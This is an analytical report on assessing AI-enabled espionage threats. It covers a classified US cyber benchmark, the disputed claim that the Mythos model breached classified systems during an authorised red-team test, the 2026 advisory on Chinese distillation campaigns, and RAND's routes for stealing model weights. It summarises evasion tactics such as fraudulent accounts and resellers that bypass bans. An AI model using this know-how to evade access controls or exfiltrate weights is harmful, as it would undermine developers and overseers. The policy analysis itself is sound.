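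A capability test is strong evidence of what a model can do, but not of most other things an intelligence assessment must cover. The Kimi K3 result is good evidence that anyone with enough computing power can now run a model that sometimes completes a long intrusion against an undefended network. To reach a judgement about North Korean spying, for example, an analyst also needs evidence that North Korea has the hardware, wants to use it for this purpose and can reach the target.

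### The classified benchmark

The US government has begun to build its own test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

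In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) gives a sensible reason for the secrecy: a published benchmark would let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores useless.

Little has become public since. In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The deadline for a definition was 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what either means. The White House did not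 plan to publish the framework, and companies without an invitation did not learn what it contained. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

"State of the art" is a poor measure of danger if the framework uses the term literally, because it depends on what other models can do. A model that could break into hospitals would drop below the threshold once several better ones appeared, although the hospitals would be no safer. The framework also excludes open-weight models, which spies can most easily run unobserved. This does limited harm to assessment, since the NSA can download and test these models like anyone else. But the agency loses the chance to test them before release, and nobody can recall them afterward.

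On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. His remarks therefore do not show that the programme was running.

Critics object to the arrangement for different reasons. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complains that developers cannot refuse the label even if they decline to hand over a model, and cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that he saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objects to the secrecy, because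 the public cannot tell whether the rules protect them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors. This is the most important objection for the quality of the assessments. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would be judging. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to find technical mistakes than to resist pressure from above.

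One source of public evidence may be shrinking. CAISI had published its tests of Chinese models, including security weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's, but in June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let it keep publishing as far as possible (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). His request seems reasonable, because the British institute publishes how many attempts its models made and how many succeeded, and does so without giving attackers a usable exploit. American agencies could do the same for at least some of their tests.

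### How one report becomes two

Even good evidence misleads if analysts count it twice. Suppose they start with a 20 per cent probability that a foreign service has begun using AI agents against drone manufacturers. A source then reports that it has. Based on the source's record, the analysts would expect such a report 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false.

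In 100 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 20, and the source would report it in 16 of those. The claim would be false in the other 80, and the source would still report it in 24 of those. So 16 of the 40 reports would be correct, and a report raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 to 40 per cent.

A week later a second agency circulates the same claim. If it has a source of its own, equally reliable and independent of the first, the analysts can repeat the calculation from the new starting point:

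(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64 per cent

But if the second agency is only repeating the first source, it would have circulated the claim whether or not the claim was true, so its report adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 40 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the report for independent evidence would wrongly move the claim from "unlikely" to "likely" on the American scale.

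Agencies can easily mistake several reports from one source for independent confirmation, because they hide their sources, even from each other. A report may pass through a foreign partner, be reworded and return looking like a new one. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made them up. The risk is higher with AI-enabled espionage because a few companies produce most of the public evidence and others cite them. A government paper, a think-tank study and ten news articles about GTG-1002 may all rely on one Anthropic report.

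When a second agency repeats another's claim, its report deserves some weight if it checked the claim against its own intercepts first, though less than a fully independent report would. An analyst therefore needs to find out how each agency came to believe the claim, as well as how many agencies believe it.

### Senator Warner's claim about Mythos

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

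The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June. About a week later it spread on social media as a story that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. Tom's Hardware reports that the article's author then publicly said this was false and that the episode had been an authorised red-team test, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports that an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had merely found vulnerabilities within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's account as of 21 June.

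Warner and the official disagree about whether the model broke into systems or only found vulnerabilities in them. The difference matters because other defences may still stop an attacker who has found a vulnerability. It is also unclear what "almost all" refers to. Warner spoke of "our classified systems", but IBTimes UK paraphrased him as meaning nearly every system on which the NSA tested the model. If the agency tested it on a dozen systems, the second claim is far smaller than the first. It is also not publicly known whether the model started with access inside a network, as red teams often do. An outside attacker would first have to get that access.

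Some independent evidence makes the milder version believable. The Next Web (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. Neither is evidence of whether the model got into any classified systems, or how many.

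The many articles about the claim add almost no evidence, because they all go back to one sentence by a senator about a conversation with a general. The claim has still reached more formal literature. The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that Mythos "reportedly proved capable" of breaching the government's most sensitive classified systems in hours. "Reportedly" correctly marks the claim as secondhand, but the sentence omits the red-team setting, and an official who read both CSIS and the Economist could easily mistake them for independent sources.

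Mythos very likely found vulnerabilities in some classified systems within hours during an authorised test, since Warner and the unnamed official agree on that much. It is unclear whether it then exploited them. The claim that "almost all" of the systems were affected deserves low confidence until the NSA or someone else who saw the results describes them.

Even the strongest version would be limited evidence about foreign spies. The most sensitive classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a spy needs a way in before a model's skill is useful. Also, only vetted partners had access to Mythos at the time. The test suggests how exposed those networks would be if an adversary had a comparable model and was already inside.

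### Threat inflation and late reaction

Some critics complain that official assessments exaggerate. Agencies that warn of a danger tend to receive money and powers to deal with it, and the people who repeat the warning often have their own aims. Warner wanted a testing law, and the NSA wants access to every model. A developer whose product alarms generals also gains a reputation for having the best product. These incentives make exaggeration less likely than understatement to be challenged before it reaches the public, but they do not make the warnings false.

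Vague wording can have a similar effect. CSIS writes that, according to most assessments, China either already has models with capabilities like those of Mythos or will have them in slightly less than a year. IAPS put China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier. These estimates are compatible, but a hurried reader will conclude from the first that China already has such models and from the second that there is still plenty of time.

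The opposite complaint is that governments react too late. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) describes the response by officials and Anthropic to the sudden restriction of the company's models in June as a "pickup game", in which they made up the rules as they went along without an agreed set of facts. She expects biological misuse to be the next problem. Government and industry have some channels for sharing information about cyber-attacks but none for biological threats. Annual assessments also go out of date quickly if model performance doubles every four months, as IAPS estimates, because it doubles three times between one assessment and the next.

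Both complaints can be right, because officials may overstate an incident that has already caught their attention and still be slow to prepare for one that hasn't happened. Some of the exaggeration probably comes from a belief that nobody will act on a danger unless analysts call it "likely".

Even when a harm is unlikely, a precaution against it is worth taking if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds the precaution's cost. In an invented example, a measure that costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million is worth taking at any probability above 2 per cent, which is a "remote chance" on the British scale. The calculation is crude because few measures work perfectly and nobody knows the loss exactly. But it allows analysts to report a low probability honestly while officials still act on it, and it makes clear that the decision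 belongs to the officials.

Outsiders could settle more of this argument if agencies published how often their forecasts came true. Over many forecasts, events that the NCSC calls "unlikely" should happen about 25 to 35 per cent of the time. The centre is underestimating threats if these events happen much more often than that, and exaggerating if they almost never happen. The published judgements about AI are still too few for this check, and many lack a clear test of whether they came true.

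### Would an AI threat fusion centre help?

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, a standing body in which government and the frontier companies would pool what they know about how hostile actors seek and use dangerous AI capabilities. She argues that the trust and procedures for sharing this information have to exist before the next crisis. A similar plan from IAPS includes dedicated channels for sending threat information to companies at suitable levels of classification. It also lists observable warning signs, each tied to a response agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls.

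The list of warning signs is the best answer to the criticism that assessments come too late. If officials decide in advance what they will do when, for example, an open-weight model passes a certain test, they don't have to start debating their response on the day it does.

A fusion centre could also reduce double counting, but only if its staff can see where each report came from. If two agencies send in the same claim, someone with access to both files can find out whether the claim came from a single source. Without that access, the centre could make matters worse by putting its own name on a weak report and sending it to every agency. The agencies would then quote it back to one another. Governments would be wise to keep at least one group of analysts outside the centre, with the original evidence and permission to disagree.

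Companies may hesitate to take part. Hersman herself says that trust is low after the June restrictions, which the government imposed because of a safeguard bypass that Anthropic considered narrow. A developer that reports a worrying test result has to wonder whether the government will respond with advice or another order. The centre would therefore get more candid information if the officials who receive it did not also decide on restrictions, though no arrangement can stop a government from acting on something serious it learns. A fusion centre would also hold a lot of sensitive model details and threat data, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting these in federal systems could attract attackers.

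Pooling companies' data would also reveal little about spies who run open-weight models on their own computers. Agencies would still have to learn about those spies through traditional intelligence work.

Agencies could get some of the benefit without a new institution by giving every original source a code that stays with its information through each later report. An analyst who receives two reports with the same code would then know to count them once. The code would not have to reveal who the source is. It would make double counting harder inside government, where the consequences are greater than in the press, though it would not have caught the press's repetition of Warner's claim.

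## How governments issue warnings, and the distillation case of 2026

Once an agency reaches an assessment, it must decide whom to tell and how much. A developer may need the account numbers behind a campaign, while a minister choosing an AI supplier may only need to know that the campaign exists. Governments therefore use several channels. In 2026 the United States used most of them to warn about Chinese companies copying American models.

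### The channels

There are five main channels. The entries in the table are typical, and exceptions are common.

| Channel | Main audience | Detail | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Executives, politicians, the public | Low | Weeks or months |
| Technical advisory | Security staff | High on methods, low on sources | Weeks or months |
| Private briefing | Selected companies | Highest | Hours or days |
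| Diplomatic message | Foreign governments | Low to moderate | Days |
| Standing sharing body | Its members | Mostly technical | Minutes to days |

A leaders' statement contains little that a specialist doesn't know, but an executive who would never open a technical document may read it and approve a budget. Security staff get more from an advisory, which describes an attacker's methods in enough detail for them to search their own systems for signs of them. Advisories are slow to appear, partly because every agency that signs one has to agree to the text.

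Officials can share the most detail in a private briefing, including the names of particular accounts or employees. But a briefing helps only the companies they invite, and a start-up with a strong model and no contacts in Washington may hear nothing. Governments send diplomatic messages to other governments, sometimes as a demarche, a formal protest or request.

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a standing body that circulates warnings all year and whose members exchange reports of attacks. These centres distribute material widely, sometimes to industries for which it has little relevance. For example, two days after the September advisory on distillation, the water industry's centre, WaterISAC, summarised it for members in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), although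 few water utilities have frontier models.

### Secrecy and usefulness

The details that make a warning useful can also expose its source. In a hypothetical example, an agency is reading the messages of a company that resells access to American models, and learns which forty accounts the reseller will use next week. If the agency gives a developer the list, the developer can close all forty within minutes. But the reseller will see that someone knew which accounts to close, and may change how it communicates. If it does, the agency will have stopped a week of copying but will no longer be able to monitor the reseller.

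Agencies have several ways around this. They can describe a pattern that would lead the developer to the accounts anyway, such as forty subscriptions with similar payment details. They can wait until the information could have come from many places. They can also look for the same fact in a source they can cite openly, such as a company's published findings.

American intelligence reports often have a "tearline". The full report appears above the line, and below it is a version that omits sensitive sources and methods so that officials can share it with people who have a lower clearance or none. A separate set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol, sets how widely recipients may share a warning, from "red", which restricts it to the people who received it directly, to "clear", which lets anyone share it.

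These methods all make the warning less useful. Searching for a pattern takes a developer longer than checking a list, and the pattern will match some innocent customers. Anyone who sees only the less sensitive version also has to take the agency's word for much of it. That may not matter when the agency advises installing an update, but it matters a good deal when the agency accuses a named company.

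### The distillation warnings of February to June

Developers made the first detailed accusations in February 2026. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them. Lawfare notes that Google reported attempts to distill its Gemini models, including one that used 100,000 queries.

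Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. This helps explain why a developer that looks at accounts one at a time might miss such a campaign. Banning accounts helped only briefly, because the operators replaced them within hours. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests.

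The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, to the heads of departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* identifies it as NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes his promises to tell American developers about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, and work out best practices with them. He also promised to "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

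Developers probably learned little about the campaigns from the memorandum, since they had reported much of the activity themselves, but they did gain official backing. Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed the memorandum and called distillation attacks "a serious national security threat". The memorandum also had a diplomatic audience, since President Trump was about to visit Beijing, as Axios pointed out.

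On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world. The department told staff to raise the extraction and distillation of American models with their foreign counterparts, and sent a separate demarche to Beijing, according to Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). Reuters had obtained the cable, and its reporting made the warning public within a day or two.

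GMA Network's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* reports that the cable's purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The warning to foreign governments was therefore meant to cover the models as products they might buy, as well as the copying itself. Such a warning may be correct, but it also helps American developers sell their own models, so foreign officials have good reason to ask for evidence.

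A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington was extending its domestic policy into diplomacy and preparing for export controls and sanctions aimed at models. The phrase about groundwork gives this reading some support. In June, Kratsios more specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

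### The advisory of 8 September

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI was the most detailed of these warnings, and its "clear" label let anyone pass it on. The agencies accused six companies:

| Company | Period | Models it allegedly copied from | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning and specialist skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Coding and mathematics for its Kimi models |
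| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also describe how the companies got access. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through aggregators that hide user details, and through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around bans on Chinese customers. If an AI developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of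 the model's release.

Security teams can use this material, but outsiders can't check much of it because the agencies mostly state what the companies did without showing how they know. The agencies also draw on industry disclosures, such as those about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the advisory does not fully corroborate the developers' claims. The parts about StepFun and Z.AI, which Anthropic had not accused in February, are more likely to be new evidence.

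The DeepSeek entry contains a mistake about dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Later versions of V3 might explain why the list includes models newer than R1, but Sonnet 4.5 cannot fit the stated period. The mistake suggests that nobody checked the list carefully against release dates, though it doesn't discredit the whole advisory.

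The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which involved billions of tokens. Even ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. The companies may still have gained a great deal, because a small number of good answers late in training can improve a model a lot. But to show that distillation was the core of their work, the agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would have been without it.

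The agencies are more cautious in claiming that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, and SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence of state coordination. American agencies can be much blunter when they think they have the evidence, as in August 2025, when CISA and its partners blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for breaking into networks around the world.

Awareness is also a weak claim for the later part of the period, because Beijing had known of the allegation at least since it received a formal American complaint in April. The claim is easily overstated, too. CyberScoop described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders, which goes beyond awareness.

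The agencies asked American AI companies to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and traffic, to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and to share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. These requests were not compulsory. MeriTalk reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, "strongly" urged companies to take immediate steps.

Publishing the second request made altered answers less effective, because they work best if the copier doesn't suspect them. The effect was probably small, since the agencies believe the Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they receive to catch such measures. SecureWorld also warns that honest customers with heavy traffic may now wonder whether their own answers have been altered.

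### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It said Washington was applying a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models, and was using security agencies to protect private commercial interests. It also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

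The charge of a double standard has some merit, but the cases differ. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and invite others to build on them, whereas the agencies allege that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and hidden routes to access closed models. The ministry's reply did not address the alleged accounts or routes, but it objected to "broad geographical restrictions" in American user agreements as unfair. That objection might excuse a customer who evades a ban, but it isn't a denial that anyone did so.

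AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own efforts. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company facing possible sanctions has little to gain from discussing its training data with a reporter.

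### Espionage, theft or breach of contract?

People who agree about what happened use different terms for it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) calls it espionage, while a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, calls it theft. The three agencies accuse the companies of "malicious" activity, but the specific violation they name is a breach of the developers' terms of use.

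Espionage is the hardest label to defend on the public evidence. The espionage counts against Linwei Ding failed for lack of evidence about his knowledge and intent, and the same kind of evidence is missing in the distillation case. Officials in Beijing probably knew about the copying, but that does not show what the companies intended.

Trade-secret theft can occur without a foreign government's involvement, but the information taken must be secret. A developer sells its model's answers to millions of customers, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected answers can be a trade secret. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes that Congress treat the entities identified under the House bill as having engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

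A charge of unauthorised access to computers may fit better, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions. Breach of contract is the simplest claim, since the developers' terms forbid this kind of copying, but a company that bought access through a reseller might argue that it never agreed to those terms. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of its terms of service.

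The word "theft" is awkward for American developers because, as CyberScoop notes, writers, artists and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. If the developers win by arguing that a model may learn from other people's work, they will find it harder to object when a model learns from theirs, though they could still object to the fake accounts.

Breach of contract is therefore the best-supported label, unauthorised access is plausible as well, and espionage remains unproven. The label affects who is expected to act, because companies usually enforce their own contracts while governments deal with espionage. If Washington is right that copied models could strengthen the Chinese military, it has a reason to act whichever label applies.

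### The missing place to share information

The advisory's third request, that companies compare what they see, is sensible because the copiers spread their traffic over several providers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is the closest thing to such a place. Its members have exchanged some information about distillation. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little because they were unsure what competition law allows. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse can look like a cartel, even when those customers are fraudulent.

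In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government announced the AI-ISAC, a centre under the Department of Homeland Security that would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. By early December 2026, there was little public sign that it had opened. Even if it were working, rival developers might not use it to compare suspicious accounts, because the plan was aimed at industries such as energy and banking.

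In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies, utilities and banks use it to coordinate the repair of software flaws that AI models find (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Fixing these flaws can close off ways for spies to enter a network, but Gold Eagle isn't meant for reports about the spies themselves.

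CISA has also set up ANCHOR-CI, a group of advisory councils through which government and critical infrastructure operators exchange information. Its initial term is two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). AI is not an officially designated critical infrastructure sector, but an August report proposes adding it, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

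CISA's position looks weaker than that proposal would require. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that the task force did not include CISA, and that experts feared the task force would therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA already works with many of those organisations.

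### Legal protection for companies that share

Most American sharing of cyber threat data relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015, a name unrelated to the agency CISA. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the main protections. A company that shares threat information under the act gets an antitrust exemption and keeps its attorney-client privilege, and the government must treat its commercial information as confidential. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing.

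Congress has extended the act for short periods, but it lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. In February Congress renewed it until 30 September, retroactive to the first lapse, and a stopgap funding bill later extended it to 11 December. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

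Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). As of 23 November, the act was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

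The effect of another lapse is hard to predict. Industry associations told House leaders in July that one would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk". But the lapse of autumn 2025 seems to have had limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have kept sharing information because they expected Congress to restore the protection, as it did. They would have less reason to expect this if a lapse lasted longer.

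Renewing the act probably wouldn't be enough to solve the problem with distillation, because it was written for cyber threats, and a lawyer may doubt that excessive querying by a paying customer counts as one. Just Security's article on the April measures argues that narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will still restrict it. Its author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance, to be followed by an explicit exemption from Congress. The request seems practical, since the two agencies issued similar guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, a year before Congress passed the act.

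The House bill would let developers report distillation to the Department of Commerce voluntarily and confidentially. IAPS found four gaps in the spring text, two of which affect information sharing. The bill did not address antitrust and data-privacy obstacles to cooperation between companies. It also did not expressly allow Commerce to pass the reports to the rest of the government, so an intelligence agency might never see accounts it could have recognised.

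### The Five Eyes warnings of June

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned executives that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They named no developer or model, as IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* observed, although the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models ten days earlier.

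Leaving out the names made sense for this audience. A hospital or bank needs the same defences whichever model an attacker uses, and a reference to Anthropic would have drawn attention to its dispute with Washington. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) lists the five actions that the agencies recommended:

- Reduce the number of systems exposed to the outside.
- Install security updates faster.
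- Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
- Tighten control over who can access critical systems.
- Prepare and test plans for an incident.

None of this advice is new. AI makes the second item more urgent because it lets attackers turn a newly published flaw into a working attack sooner. The statement was probably most useful for getting executives to pay for work their security staff had already requested.

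The Financial Times complained that the agencies described an arms race without making clear what governments were doing to make their countries safer. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* quotes this criticism, which seems fair. The forecast is also hard to test, because the agencies did not specify what would have to happen, or within how many months, for it to come true.

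Earlier in June the alliance had warned that Chinese military intelligence services were posing as recruiters on professional networking sites to approach people with access to classified or privileged information. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the description of China as a "spy threat" and said that the Five Eyes countries spy extensively themselves.

The warning about recruiters did not need secret details to be useful. Someone offered good pay to write a short report for an unknown consultancy needs to recognise the pattern, and can do so without knowing which officer is behind it or how the agencies found out. The same applies to AI engineers, whose knowledge a foreign service may want as much as their employer's files. A warning about a campaign against a developer's servers is harder to make useful without such details, because the defenders need specifics.

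### China's public warnings

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warns the public far more often than most Western services do. It opened an account on the messaging app WeChat in August 2023 by calling on all of society to take part in counterintelligence. It regularly posts about foreign agents who recruit through job advertisements and social media, and asks readers to report suspicions to a hotline. In August 2025 it warned that false or malicious training data could corrupt AI models.

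The ministry also accuses foreign governments directly. In October 2025 it said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Centre, which keeps China's standard time, and published some technical claims about the operation. As with the American advisory, outsiders cannot easily check the accusation because the accuser holds most of the evidence.

The ministry, however, usually addresses ordinary citizens and employees, whereas the September advisory was written mainly for a handful of developers. Addressing the public suits warnings about recruitment, which anyone might encounter. It may also make people suspicious of harmless foreign contacts, and the ministry has little reason to see that as a drawback.

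### Do warnings change what companies do?

There is little public evidence that warnings change what AI developers do. Measuring the effect would require knowing what a company did before and after a warning, and what it would have done without one. Developers rarely publish enough even to compare their practices before and after.

In the distillation case, the companies seem to have had some influence on the government. According to Just Security's account of the February disclosures, Anthropic was already using software to recognise distillation traffic and working on ways to make its models' answers less useful to copiers. The agencies recommended both kinds of measure in September. The advisory may still have helped smaller developers that had not thought of them.

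The warnings do not seem to have deterred the copiers much. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, four months after its own disclosure and more than a month after the White House memorandum and the message to Beijing. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the other companies became more careful or copied less.

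The evidence for sharing information during an incident is somewhat better. Wiley Rein credits cooperation between companies and the FBI with containing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American telecommunications networks, and with producing information that went to 80 other countries. The FBI also praised this cooperation, but it was judging its own work, and nobody knows how the response would have gone without cooperation.

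Government warnings may matter more when spies misuse a model than when rivals copy it. A developer loses money when a rival copies its model, so it has reason to act before any official asks. When a spy uses the model to break into someone else's network, the victim suffers most of the harm, and the developer may not know about the spy until an agency tells it. A private warning with a few account details could make a large difference, but the public would probably never hear of it.

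## Protecting model weights, premises and staff from spies

A government warning helps a developer only if the developer can still act on it. After a single theft of model weights, there may be nothing left to do, because the developer cannot recall a copied file the way it can close a spy's account. Whoever has the file can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, since retraining a model slightly costs far less than building one.

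A frontier model's weights are an unusually concentrated target because they hold the results of months of computing and the work of hundreds of people. A large model's weights take up roughly a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief still needs expensive chips to run the model at scale, and the copy loses value as better models appear. A foreign service would therefore prefer lasting access to a developer over a single copy.

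### How a thief could reach the weights

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that lists 38 routes an attacker could take. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from 2025, reprints the list. Sella Nevo led the RAND study, and he wrote the essay for IFP, an American think tank. Most of the routes belong to one of four types:

- Network intrusion: the attacker gets in over the internet, with a stolen password or an unknown software flaw, and works towards the servers that hold the weights.
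- Supplier compromise: the attacker tampers with something the developer buys or borrows, such as a chip, a cloud service or a piece of open-source code.
- Physical access: someone plants a device, opens a server or picks up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.
- Insiders: a foreign service bribes or threatens an employee, or gets its own candidate hired.

Business partners can leak weights as well. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, the French developer, put one of its models online. No intelligence service was involved, but the case shows that a developer's security also depends on everyone it has given a copy to.

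A spy can choose the easiest route, so a developer gains little from perfecting its network defences if a cleaner can walk up to the servers. RAND's scale of security levels is useful because a developer reaches a level only when it can probably stop a given attacker on every route.

### RAND's five security levels

The study describes each attacker by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. The figures are orders of magnitude. The last column gives typical examples of protective measures, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

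| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 | Regular updates, sound passwords |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Two-step logins, weights kept on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, months, $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, an insider-threat programme |
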